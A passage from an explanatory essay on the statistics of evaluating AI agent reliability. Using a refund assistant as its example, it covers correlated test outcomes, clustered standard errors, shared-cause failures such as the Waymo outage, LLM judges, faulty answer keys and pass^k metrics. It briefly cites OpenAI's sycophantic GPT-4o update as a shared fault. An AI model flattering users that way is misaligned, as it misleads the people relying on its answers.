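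For rare failures, it is therefore better to monitor things that happen often. If unusual requests rise from 5% to 20% of the total, their daily count goes from 500 to 2,000, and the retailer will notice on the first day, long before it could detect the extra failures. It can also count near misses, such as refunds that the checker blocked. Bishop and colleagues call such measures leading indicators, and say that the main difficulty is establishing how they relate to accidents. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) suggests logging each decision with the software version and operating conditions, which at least lets an assessor separate evidence from before and after a known change.

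After its three faults, Anthropic said it would continuously run quality evaluations on the systems that serve its users. The retailer could similarly send the same 3,000 requests to its assistant every night. Large changes to the model would show up quickly, but the routing fault, at its original rate of 0.8%, would affect only about 24 of those requests. At the failure rates assumed earlier, that would add about one failure every four nights to the usual one or two a night. A fixed set of requests also can't show that customers have begun to ask for something new, and if nobody updates the expected answers when the policy changes, the assistant will keep passing with outdated answers.

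## Whether failures are independent of one another

The third premise, independence, matters to the retailer in two ways. If the outcomes of the 3,000 test requests are related, the clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies. If failures after launch are related, more than two years' worth could occur in one day, even if the average is exactly as predicted. Either problem can occur without the other. A test full of near-copies is weak evidence even if the assistant's failures will be spread evenly through the year, and testing 3,000 unrelated requests in one afternoon won't reveal a fault that occurs on another day.

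### Related requests in a test

Suppose staff build the test by picking 300 customers and taking ten requests from each. A customer tends to buy similar goods and describe problems in a similar way, so an assistant that handles one of her requests correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. Write r for the correlation between the outcomes of two requests from the same customer. It is 0 if one outcome is no guide to the other, and 1 if all ten always succeed or fail together. For groups of m requests,

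design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · r.

With ten requests per customer and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The test's 3,000 requests are then about as informative as 3,000 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 545 independent ones. This raises the rule-of-three bound from 0.001 to 0.0055, and the number of wrongful refunds it allows from ten a day to 55.

When a test finds no failures, 0.0055 is a cautious bound, because the same correlation can arise in ways that weaken the test less. If half the customers each send ten copies of one request and the other half each send ten unrelated requests, the average correlation is also 0.5, but the test contains 150 + 1,500 = 1,650 separate requests and the bound is 0.0018.

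The retailer also needs a value for r, but a test with no failures can't show whether failures cluster. Staff could estimate r from the failures of an earlier version, or assume the worst and count each customer once, which gives 300 tests and a bound of 0.01. Taking one request from each of 3,000 customers is better because it avoids the problem. Drawing requests at random from a whole year's log has nearly the same effect, since few customers will appear twice.

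### Clustered standard errors

Many language-model benchmarks contain groups of this kind. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and MGSM consists of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such benchmarks, a technique from the social sciences. A standard error measures how far a score would typically vary if someone repeated the test with new questions. The clustered version starts from the ordinary one and adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

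clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions that share a group. If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the questions in a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. Because the products are calculated from the scores, there is no need to choose a value of r in advance.

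Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio between the two versions gives the equivalent number of independent questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
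| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

The correction is large for DROP but very small for RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage. MGSM has groups of ten, like the refund test, and its ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28.

Ignoring the groups can make a chance difference look like a real one. Miller gives an invented example in which two models score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM. The gap is 2.1 standard errors by the ordinary formula, enough to pass the usual significance test, but only 1.2 when clustering is taken into account. Miller also thinks the confidence intervals for reading comprehension in Meta's Llama 3 report were probably too narrow.

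*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that makes the calculation easy. The paper argues that the statistics have been available for decades but evaluators lacked a standard, tested tool. It attributes the threefold increase to repeated answers to the same question, although Miller measured it on questions that share a passage. The same correction applies to repeated answers because they also form a cluster.

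Clustering the standard errors doesn't help with the refund test, however. If every request succeeds, every score equals the average, so the standard error is zero with or without clustering.

### When one failure makes the next more likely

Tests that run one after another can also affect each other, for instance if a fault corrupts something the assistant keeps in memory. Salako and Muhammad concede that independence is "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions by a safety monitor in a self-driving car, because the road rarely changes much between decisions.

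Salako and Zhao, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a simple Markov model, in which the chance of failure depends only on what happened last time. It has two parameters: the overall probability of failure, x, and the probability that another failure follows a failure, λ. For the overall rate to stay at x, the probability of failure after a success must be

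x · (1 − λ) ÷ (1 − x).

If λ equals x, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts with an average length of 1/(1 − λ), separated by longer clean stretches. The chance of n clean tests is then

(1 − x) · [1 − x(1 − λ)/(1 − x)]^(n−1),

which for small x is close to e^(−n(1−λ)x). A clean run of n tests therefore counts as only n(1 − λ) independent ones. If failures come in pairs on average (λ = 0.5), the refund test is worth 1,500 requests and the bound doubles to 0.002. If they come in tens (λ = 0.9), it is worth 300, and the bound is 0.01.

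At λ = 1, every request has the same outcome as the first. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.001 therefore has a 99.9% chance of passing a test of any length. Salako and Zhao (2022) make the same point in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, where a system that misses a target failure rate of one in 10,000 can still have up to a 99.99% chance of passing every test.

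### What a small doubt does

Few assessors know λ, but many would admit to a small doubt about independence. Salako and Zhao add that doubt to conservative Bayesian inference. Take the assessor from before, who is 90% sure that the assistant's failure rate is at most 0.0001 and wants to claim that it is at most 0.001. Suppose she also gives a 1% probability to some positive correlation between outcomes. The least favourable prior puts that 1% at a rate just above 0.001 with λ = 1. After 30,000 clean requests, the weights are:

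- rate 0.0001: 0.9 × 0.9999^30,000 = 0.0448
- rate just above 0.001, independent: 0.09 × 0.999^30,000, which is practically zero
- rate just above 0.001, fully correlated: 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999

Her confidence is 0.0448 divided by the total, or 82%. With no doubt about independence, it would be almost 100%.

| Clean requests | Confidence with no doubt | With 0.1% doubt | With 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
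| 1,000 | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 98% | 82% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 4% | 0.4% |

Confidence eventually falls as the clean record grows, because even a good assistant that fails once in 10,000 requests would almost certainly have failed at least once in 100,000 if failures were independent. Full correlation explains the clean record better. Successes might cluster because the test requests were all easy or because the staff checking the answers missed the failures, and Salako and Zhao give both reasons.

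A slight increase in doubt about independence can raise the bound sharply. After 3,000 clean requests, this assessor's 95% bound is 0.00035 with no doubt, 0.0009 with a 3% doubt, and 0.12 with a 4% doubt. More clean tests make it less likely that the assistant is bad and its failures are independent, but not that it is bad and its failures are correlated. Once the doubt is too large for 95% confidence, more testing can't help. Salako and Zhao report a similar jump for a system that has passed 100,000 tests. Its 99% bound is 0.000047 if the tests are certainly independent, but 0.1, over 2,000 times as high, if the assessor has a 0.35% doubt.

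In other circumstances, doubt about independence hardly matters. The first two rows of the table differ by at most a point. Salako and Zhao likewise find that assessors who doubt independence and those who assume it agree closely at first, and that they agree for longest if they began with strong confidence in the system. Suspecting negative correlation, where a failure makes the next one less likely, also makes almost no difference to what an assessor concludes from a clean record. And if her 90% belief is that the assistant has no fault at all, clean tests can never reduce her confidence, which with a 1% doubt rises towards a limit of 98.9%.

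An isolated failure can help an assessor gain confidence, because the success that follows it rules out full correlation. If the assistant fails at request 1,200 and succeeds at 1,201, enough later successes can raise confidence towards certainty. But each failure also greatly increases the number of successes needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. In Salako and Zhao's analysis, an assessor who thinks positive correlation is at least as probable as a very low failure rate has zero confidence after a few isolated failures, however many successes follow.

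I think the worst case is too pessimistic for the refund assistant if each test request comes from a different customer and starts in a fresh session, because I don't see how one wrong decision could then make all the others wrong. If the assessor can justify assuming that bursts last no more than ten requests on average, so that λ is at most 0.9, then with the same 1% doubt her confidence after 30,000 clean requests rises from 82% to 98.9%. Running another 70,000 tests without that assumption would raise her confidence less.

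### Failures that share a cause

Once an assistant is in service, dependence between failures affects how harm is spread over time. For example, two assistants could each handle 10,000 requests a day and average ten failures a day. One has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each request, independently. The other fails only on one day in a thousand, when something it depends on breaks and it gets all 10,000 requests wrong.

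The assistant whose failures are independent will fail about 3,650 times a year, give or take a hundred or so. The other has a 69% chance of no failures in a year and a 31% chance of at least 10,000. A retailer could cover the first assistant's failures with a modest reserve, but it might not have enough money to cover the second's.

An afternoon's test of 3,000 requests will usually reveal a failure in the assistant whose failures are independent. That assistant has only a 5% chance of passing without a failure, while the one with the shared fault has a 99.9% chance. In design-effect terms, the 3,000 requests form one group with a correlation of 1, so they count as a single request. To support the usual bound for this kind of fault, the retailer would need clean results from 2,995 different days, which would take more than eight years.

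Monitoring is far more useful than testing against the shared fault. If staff check the log every hour and can switch the assistant off, they will stop it after about 417 failures instead of 10,000, and the long-run average falls from ten a day to about 0.4. Hourly checks would do little about the independent failures, since switching the assistant off after one doesn't prevent the next.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how a shared cause can affect a fleet. It left about a third of the city without electricity and knocked out its traffic lights. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested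 confirmation at once that a backlog formed and cars were left waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area at the time, according to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. At a later city hearing, Waymo said that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its entire fleet, which extends well beyond San Francisco. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives that number and a count of 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing*.

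The total number of stalled cars is less certain. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that a Waymo lawyer declined to give it in January, calling it a trade secret. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more and says that people had to remove about 60 cars by hand. These figures are second-hand, and one car may account for several stops.

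Asking for help is a sensible precaution for one car at one broken light. Suppose there are 70 workers and each answer takes a minute. A single car gets its answer in a minute, but if 300 cars ask together, the last waits more than four minutes. Testing a single car would not reveal this, however many broken lights it met, because the delay depends on how many other cars are asking. Waymo said that it had set up these confirmations early in its deployment and was now refining them to match its current scale. CBS News also reports that cars lost their mobile connection, which is a different explanation but still a shared cause.

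Stalled robotaxis can also stall others. Stanford CIS points to images of robotaxis blocking one another, and warns that such a jam may be hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent. Fixing one shared cause does not remove the others. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio district, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

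Language models have also had shared faults, such as Anthropic's misrouted requests and OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o. Serving more customers doesn't average out these faults, because the new customers depend on the same model and servers. An insurer that covered a hundred retailers with the same model supplier could receive a hundred claims at once. A backup model from another supplier would help only if it did not fail on the same requests.

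### Errors that carry forward in a session

A single mistake by an agent can cause several failures. Suppose the retailer has an agent process 50 refund requests per session, keeping its notes from one request to the next. At each request, the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of adopting a wrong rule, such as reading dates with the day and month swapped. From then on, it gets every decision in the session wrong.

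A test that starts a fresh session for each request would find a failure rate of 0.0001, which equals one failure a day at the retailer's volume. In use, the rate rises during a session because it becomes more likely that a slip has already occurred, and it averages about 0.0026. With 200 sessions a day, the retailer can expect one bad session a day, containing about 25 failures. Dependence therefore clusters the failures and raises their average number 25-fold.

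If the agent has a 10% chance of noticing its mistake before each new request, the expected number of failures falls to about eight a day. If it never notices its mistake but starts a new session after every ten requests, the number falls to between five and six. Starting a new session after every request brings it back to one a day, but the agent then loses whatever was useful in its notes.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that sessions like this need a fundamentally different model from theirs, and that the "input" to a system with memory may have to include everything it has received since its last reset. For the retailer, that means treating a whole session as one demand. Separate sessions can be independent even if the requests within them are not, but 3,000 requests without a failure then count as only 60 sessions without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is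 4.9% of sessions, or nearly ten failed sessions a day.

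## Whether failures are noticed and counted correctly

The fourth premise of the refund argument is that staff notice every failure. Engineers call whatever judges an output right or wrong an oracle, which may be a program, a person or another model. An oracle can judge a reactor shutdown much more easily than a refund, since two careful clerks may disagree about whether a scuffed shoe shows "reasonable wear". Staff can't rely on customers to report failures either, because few people complain about a refund they didn't deserve.

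Actions can be harder to judge than text. An agent may complete a plausible task that is slightly different from the one it was given. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for testing judges of computer-using agents, contains pairs of nearly identical tasks. Completing one when asked for the other counts as a misunderstanding, a bad side effect or a critical mistake. An action can also prevent the evidence needed to judge it from appearing. If a safety monitor makes a self-driving car brake and there is no crash, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that assessors then have to work out what would have happened without braking.

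### Missed failures and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that an oracle flags, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that it passes. (Some papers on model judges treat a correct answer as the positive result, which swaps the two terms.)

Missed failures weaken a clean test. The chance that a request produces a failure that somebody flags is the failure rate multiplied by the sensitivity, so a test of n requests with no flags limits only that product:

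bound on the failure rate = 3 ÷ (n × sensitivity).

A judge that misses half of all failures therefore doubles the bound. For the refund test, the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.002, or twenty wrongful refunds a day.

The retailer can measure sensitivity by planting known wrongful refunds among the decisions that staff check. If staff catch all 50 planted refunds, their sensitivity is at least 94% with 95% confidence, and the bound rises by only about 6%. Both statements hold together with at least 90% confidence. But planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. If staff misread the policy the same way as whoever wrote the assistant's instructions, they could catch every planted mistake and still miss all the real ones.

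False alarms matter more when a model does the checking. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.001, and the retailer's model judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Then

share flagged = 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.011.

Out of 10,000 requests a day, the judge flags about 109, of which only nine are real failures. A retailer who counted every flag as a failure would report about eleven times the true failure rate.

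### Correcting the count

If the retailer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the flagged share, q, to the failure rate, p:

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the example, it gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, the true rate.

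When failures are rare, nearly all of q is false alarms. The formula subtracts an expected false-alarm rate of 0.01 from a flagged share of 0.01089, so the estimate depends on a small remainder. If the retailer enters a specificity of 99% but the true value is 98.9%, the estimate doubles to 0.0021. If the true value is 99.1%, the estimate is negative.

To estimate a failure rate of 0.001 to within 0.001, the retailer would need to measure the judge's specificity on about 48,000 correct decisions checked by hand, even if the judge's labels were free and unlimited. Without the judge, the retailer could get the same margin by checking a random sample of about 3,800 decisions by hand.

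A poor judge also makes the denominator, known as Youden's J, small. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to failures. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the correction grows with 1/J², and recommends reporting J with an interval before trusting a corrected result. But a high J is not enough when failures are rare, as the retailer's judge shows with a J of 0.89.

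J can also differ between the models being judged. Fiedler found that one judge had a J of 0.09 on biology answers by Gemma 3, with an interval that included zero, and 0.38 on those by Qwen 2.5. Reusing one model's calibration for the other made the wrong model look better, with high apparent confidence. A retailer whose supplier updates the assistant would therefore also have to recheck the judge.

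### Correcting model judges with a few human labels

Recent methods combine many cheap labels from a model with a small human-labelled sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calculates an interval for the Rogan–Gladen estimate that includes uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. In one example, the judge correctly labels 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and marks 30% of all answers as correct. With about 200 human labels, the interval is narrower than ten percentage points.

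On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the 95% intervals for six models contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges tested on this data was accurate enough to improve on using the same number of human labels directly, although one was on an easier benchmark.

An interval ten percentage points wide may be acceptable for a win rate near 50%, but the retailer is trying to measure a rate of 0.1%. With 200 human labels, split evenly between correct decisions and wrongful refunds, its margin of error would be about 2.2 percentage points either way.

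*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a chosen threshold. The method estimates the judge's errors from the human labels, converts the threshold into a share of flagged outputs, and lowers that share to allow for uncertainty about the judge. The paper's main illustration uses 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a threshold of 25%. At the retailer's failure rate of 0.001, a random sample of 100 decisions has a 90% chance of containing no failures, so it would usually provide no information about the judge's sensitivity.

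Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when adding a judge improves on using human labels alone. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.0005 and the threshold is 0.001, a judge with 90% sensitivity helps only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 1 in 4,400 correct decisions, but the retailer's judge wrongly flags 1 in 100. They warn that their approximations may be less precise for rare failures.

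Prediction-powered inference doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's failure rate on the large sample and subtracts the amount by which the judge's rate exceeded the human labelers' rate on the small sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. A tuned version gives less weight to a less informative judge. For the retailer's judge, their variance formula implies that even unlimited judge labels would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 7%.

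Lee and colleagues show that this method becomes biased when failures are more common in the human-labelled sample than in the test, as can happen if the retailer deliberately adds known failures to the sample. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

For rare failures, I think the retailer would do better to have staff check every flag, which removes the false alarms and leaves missed failures as the only error. In a test of 30,000 requests, the judge would flag about 300. At a minute each, staff could check those in five hours, while checking every request would take 500. If none of the flags is a real failure and the judge catches 90% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ (30,000 × 0.9), or about 0.00011. If the judge catches only 30% of this assistant's failures, the bound should be three times higher, so the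 retailer needs good evidence for the 90% figure.

### Faulty answer keys

Benchmarks often judge work against an answer key, which may be wrong. In τ-bench, agents handle simulated customer-service requests, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of its 50 original airline tasks, including wrong expected answers and ambiguous instructions. If the benchmark rejected correct work on all 24 of these tasks, a perfect agent would score 52%.

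Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 tasks and compared the results with those from the full set. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy for all the agents. Safety scores and the agents' ability to predict their own errors also improved in almost every case, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. The largest gain was in how well agents' stated confidence matched their results. A wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

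Even a few faulty answer keys rule out a claim of very high reliability. If 2 keys in 1,000 reject correct answers, a perfect assistant has a measured failure rate of 0.002. Errors this common would not be unusual. Researchers reviewed all 580 tasks in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark that includes airline and retail tasks, by hand before including them and found that 101 needed correction.

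Audits of answer keys often look only for correct answers marked as failures. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares four checks of the τ-bench airline tasks, two by people and two by language models. The models had instructions to stop unless the benchmark had marked a run as a failure, so they could not discover a key that accepts wrong answers. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. This method finds errors efficiently, but measuring the overall error rate would require a random audit that included answers the key had marked correct.

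### Failures recorded without their type

Even if an oracle detects every failure, the log may not record the type of each one. Salako and Muhammad consider a driving monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They show that when an assessor knows only the total number of failures, even conservative Bayesian inference can give a result that is too optimistic.

The same calculation works for the refund assistant. Suppose it can fail by accepting late returns or by accepting goods the policy excludes. The assessor is 90% sure that its total failure rate is at most 0.0001, and certain that each kind of failure has a rate of at least one in a million. She wants to claim that the total is at most 0.001. In 7,000 requests, the assistant fails once, by accepting a late return.

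If the log records only "one failure", her conservative confidence is 95%. Under the prior least favourable to the claim, a good assistant has a total failure rate of only two in a million, which makes the single failure very unlikely but the 6,999 successes likely. A higher total rate would make the successes less likely but the failure more likely, so the prior can't make both very unlikely at once.

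Her confidence can fall if the log records the type of failure. A good assistant could have a total failure rate of 0.0001 but accept late returns only once in a million requests, with excluded goods making up nearly all its failures. For that assistant, the observed failure, an accepted late return, has a one-in-a-million chance and the 6,999 successes have only a 50% chance, so her confidence falls to 83%. The calculation that ignored failure types was conservative only among models with a single kind of failure.

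The gap can be far larger for a driving monitor with a much stricter target. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the monitor completes about 900 billion classifications without a failure and then fails once. An assessor who accounts for the type of failure needs about 10 trillion further successes to return to 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who ignores it. If the assessor can't set a minimum rate for each type of failure, her confidence drops to zero and never recovers. If there are no failures, the two calculations agree.

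An assessor whose log lacks the types can get a conservative result by repeating the typed calculation for every possible combination of types and reporting the lowest confidence. The typed calculation assumes that the recorded types are correct, since Salako and Muhammad do not model errors in recording them.

### Separate rates for failures of unequal harm

Severity is often the most important thing to record about a failure, because a plain count gives a $5 mistake the same weight as a $50,000 one. Weighting failures helps only if the weights reflect the harm. Rabanser and colleagues use weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity, so four low-severity violations count as much as one high-severity violation. They keep the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability average because averaging could hide rare but catastrophic failures. *Agent Reliability Profiles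 in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement should not receive a reliability profile, however good its average performance.

One test can cover several failure rates if the same limit applies to each. The 3,000 clean requests put an upper limit of 0.001 on each of the rates of small, medium and large wrongful refunds. But the retailer will want a much lower limit for the large ones. To show that fewer than one request in 100,000 leads to a wrongful refund above $1,000, it needs about 300,000 clean requests.

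Testers need fewer requests if they know which ones could cause a severe failure. Suppose only requests for more than $1,000 could, and these make up 1% of the total. Then 3,000 of them without a failure are enough to suggest a failure rate below about 0.001 among such requests, and so below about 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 across all requests. The original test contained only about 30 of them. Testing only some kinds of request doesn't work for a failure that any request might cause, such as revealing another customer's address.

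If the retailer sets limits for three classes of failure and wants 95% confidence that all three hold, it needs about 37% more clean tests for each. It must also measure sensitivity separately for each class, because staff who catch every wrongful refund may still overlook a leaked address.

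## Repeated runs of the same task

The retailer's staff ran each of the 3,000 requests once. The assistant can answer the same request in different ways, so a single run shows only one of its possible answers. Repeated runs show how much the answers vary, and whether the failures come from a few requests that always go wrong or from many that occasionally do.

### Why the answer can change

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities that the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same answer every time.

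Even with random sampling turned off, a model often gives different outputs when it runs the same task again. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this remaining variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1.

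Even when a model always picks the most probable token, repeated runs of the same prompt can give different answers, mainly because a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. Its software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes, and the size depends on how busy the server is. A tiny change in a sum can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, and the rest of the answer then changes too. A popular explanation was that the many cores of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gives identical results to the last bit.

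Engineers can remove this variation with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though it runs more slowly. That makes answers repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. The erratic assistant described earlier, for example, has trouble with 2% of requests and wrongly grants those in one run out of fifty. If engineers froze its random choices, it would always fail on roughly one in fifty of the troublesome requests and never on the others, so its failure probability would still be about 0.0004.

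### Measuring success over several runs

Give each task its own success probability, s, which is 1 − f(x) in the earlier notation. If runs of the same task are independent, the chance that all k runs succeed is s^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Averaging over tasks gives two measures:

pass^k = average of s^k

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − s)^k.

Researchers first used pass@k for programming tasks, where automatic tests can pick out a working program. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer expects the right answer on the first attempt.

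Nobody knows s, so testers have to estimate s^k from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded. Any k of those runs are k independent attempts, and the chance that they all succeed is s^k. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k runs from n, and C(c,k) of those choices contain only successes. The share of choices that contain only successes is therefore an unbiased estimate of s^k:

estimate of s^k = C(c,k) ÷ C(n,k).

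Suppose an agent solves a task in nine runs out of ten, and the tester wants pass^8. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and 9 of them leave out the failed run and so contain only successes. The estimate is therefore 9/45, or 0.2.

The estimate is correct on average, although 0.2 looks low for an agent that succeeded in nine of ten runs, since 0.9^8 is 0.43. If s is 0.9, there is a 35% chance that all ten runs succeed, which gives an estimate of 1. There is a 39% chance that exactly nine succeed, which gives 0.2, and a 19% chance that exactly eight succeed, which gives 0.02. The average over all possible outcomes is 0.43.

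Raising each observed success rate to the eighth power would give 0.55 on average, which is too high. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that chance errors in the observed rate don't cancel out, because an upward error raises the eighth power more than an equal downward error lowers it.

Estimates for a single task are very rough even with the correct formula. If an agent succeeds in all five runs of a task, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for that task is still 45%, as it would be for any five-run test with no failures. The estimates become useful when testers average them over many tasks.

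### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can both succeed in 90% of runs in different ways. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the predictable agent always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth.

| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^2 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| pass@2 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

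Someone who knew only the average might raise it to the eighth power and report a pass^8 of 0.43 for both agents. That is right for the erratic agent but less than half the true value for the predictable one. The shortcut gives too low a figure whenever tasks differ in difficulty. For two runs, the error has a simple form:

pass^2 = (average success)² + variance of s between tasks.

For the predictable agent, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.81 and 0.90.

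If 1,000 customers each bring a different task once, both agents fail at about 100 of the tasks. The failure rate per demand depends only on average success, so pass^k adds nothing to it. The agents differ when the same task is repeated. If the retailer has an agent place the same order with a supplier every morning, the erratic agent has a 57% chance of getting it wrong at least once in eight days. The predictable agent gets the order either right every day or wrong every day, so the retailer can tell which from the first morning's result.

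Retries help only the erratic agent. A second attempt raises its success rate from 90% to 99%, if something detects the failure and the first attempt did no damage. A wrongful refund meets neither condition, since nobody runs the request again after the money has gone out. Retrying the one task in ten that the predictable agent always fails wastes effort. The retailer would do better to learn what those tasks have in common and send them to staff, or to a different model if it doesn't fail on the same ones.

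### New tasks or more runs

A tester who can afford 1,000 runs has to choose between many tasks and many runs of each. With T tasks drawn at random and K runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the measured average as

variance = B/T + W/(T·K).

B is the variance of s between tasks, and W is the average of s(1 − s), the variance between runs of the same task. For any agent with an average of 0.9, B and W add up to 0.09. The erratic agent has all of it in W and the predictable agent all of it in B. Suppose a more typical agent has B = 0.04 and W = 0.05. The 1,000 runs then give these results:

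| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error of average success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.6 percentage points |
| 50 | 20 | 2.9 percentage points |

For estimating the average, a new task is always at least as good as another run of an old one, if both cost the same. They often don't. Somebody has to write a new task and establish the right answer, and Yao and colleagues checked each of their retail tasks with at least 40 trial runs to find ambiguities. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

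best K = √[(W/B) × (cost of preparing a task ÷ cost of a run)].

If preparing a task costs as much as 40 runs, the example agent should be run about seven times per task. The retailer, by contrast, gets new requests free from its logs. Its main expense is having staff check each decision, which costs the same for a repeat as for a new request, so it should run most requests once. It can roughly estimate B by running a few hundred requests twice and subtracting the square of the average pass rate from pass^2.

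More runs of the same tasks cannot reduce the B/T term. With 50 tasks, the example agent's standard error never falls below 2.8 points, even after a million runs of each. Repeated runs of a task form a cluster, like the benchmark questions that share a passage, and treating them as independent understates the standard error. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, while the correct figure is 0.073.

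The two assistants with a failure probability of 0.0004 each have a 30% chance of getting through 3,000 different requests without a failure. If the retailer runs each of those requests ten times, the erratic assistant's chance of a clean result falls to about 1 in 60,000. The assistant with the gift-card fault still has a 30% chance, because repeating a sample that has no gift-card requests doesn't add any. If the retailer used the same 30,000 runs on different requests instead, that assistant's chance of a clean result would fall to about 1 in 160,000.

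The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of real use. Benchmark authors usually choose their tasks deliberately, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts at each task cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### What repeated runs have shown

In τ-bench's customer-service tasks, a language model plays the customer. A run succeeds if the final database matches the expected one and the agent has given the customer the necessary information. GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models Yao and colleagues tested, succeeded in 61% of runs on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8, the average chance that all eight runs of a task succeed, was below 25%.

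People often cite this drop as evidence of how erratic agents are, which is partly right. But if GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of solving each task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have been almost certain to solve some tasks and much less likely to solve others. An agent that always solves a quarter of the tasks and has a 48% chance on each of the rest would come close to both figures.

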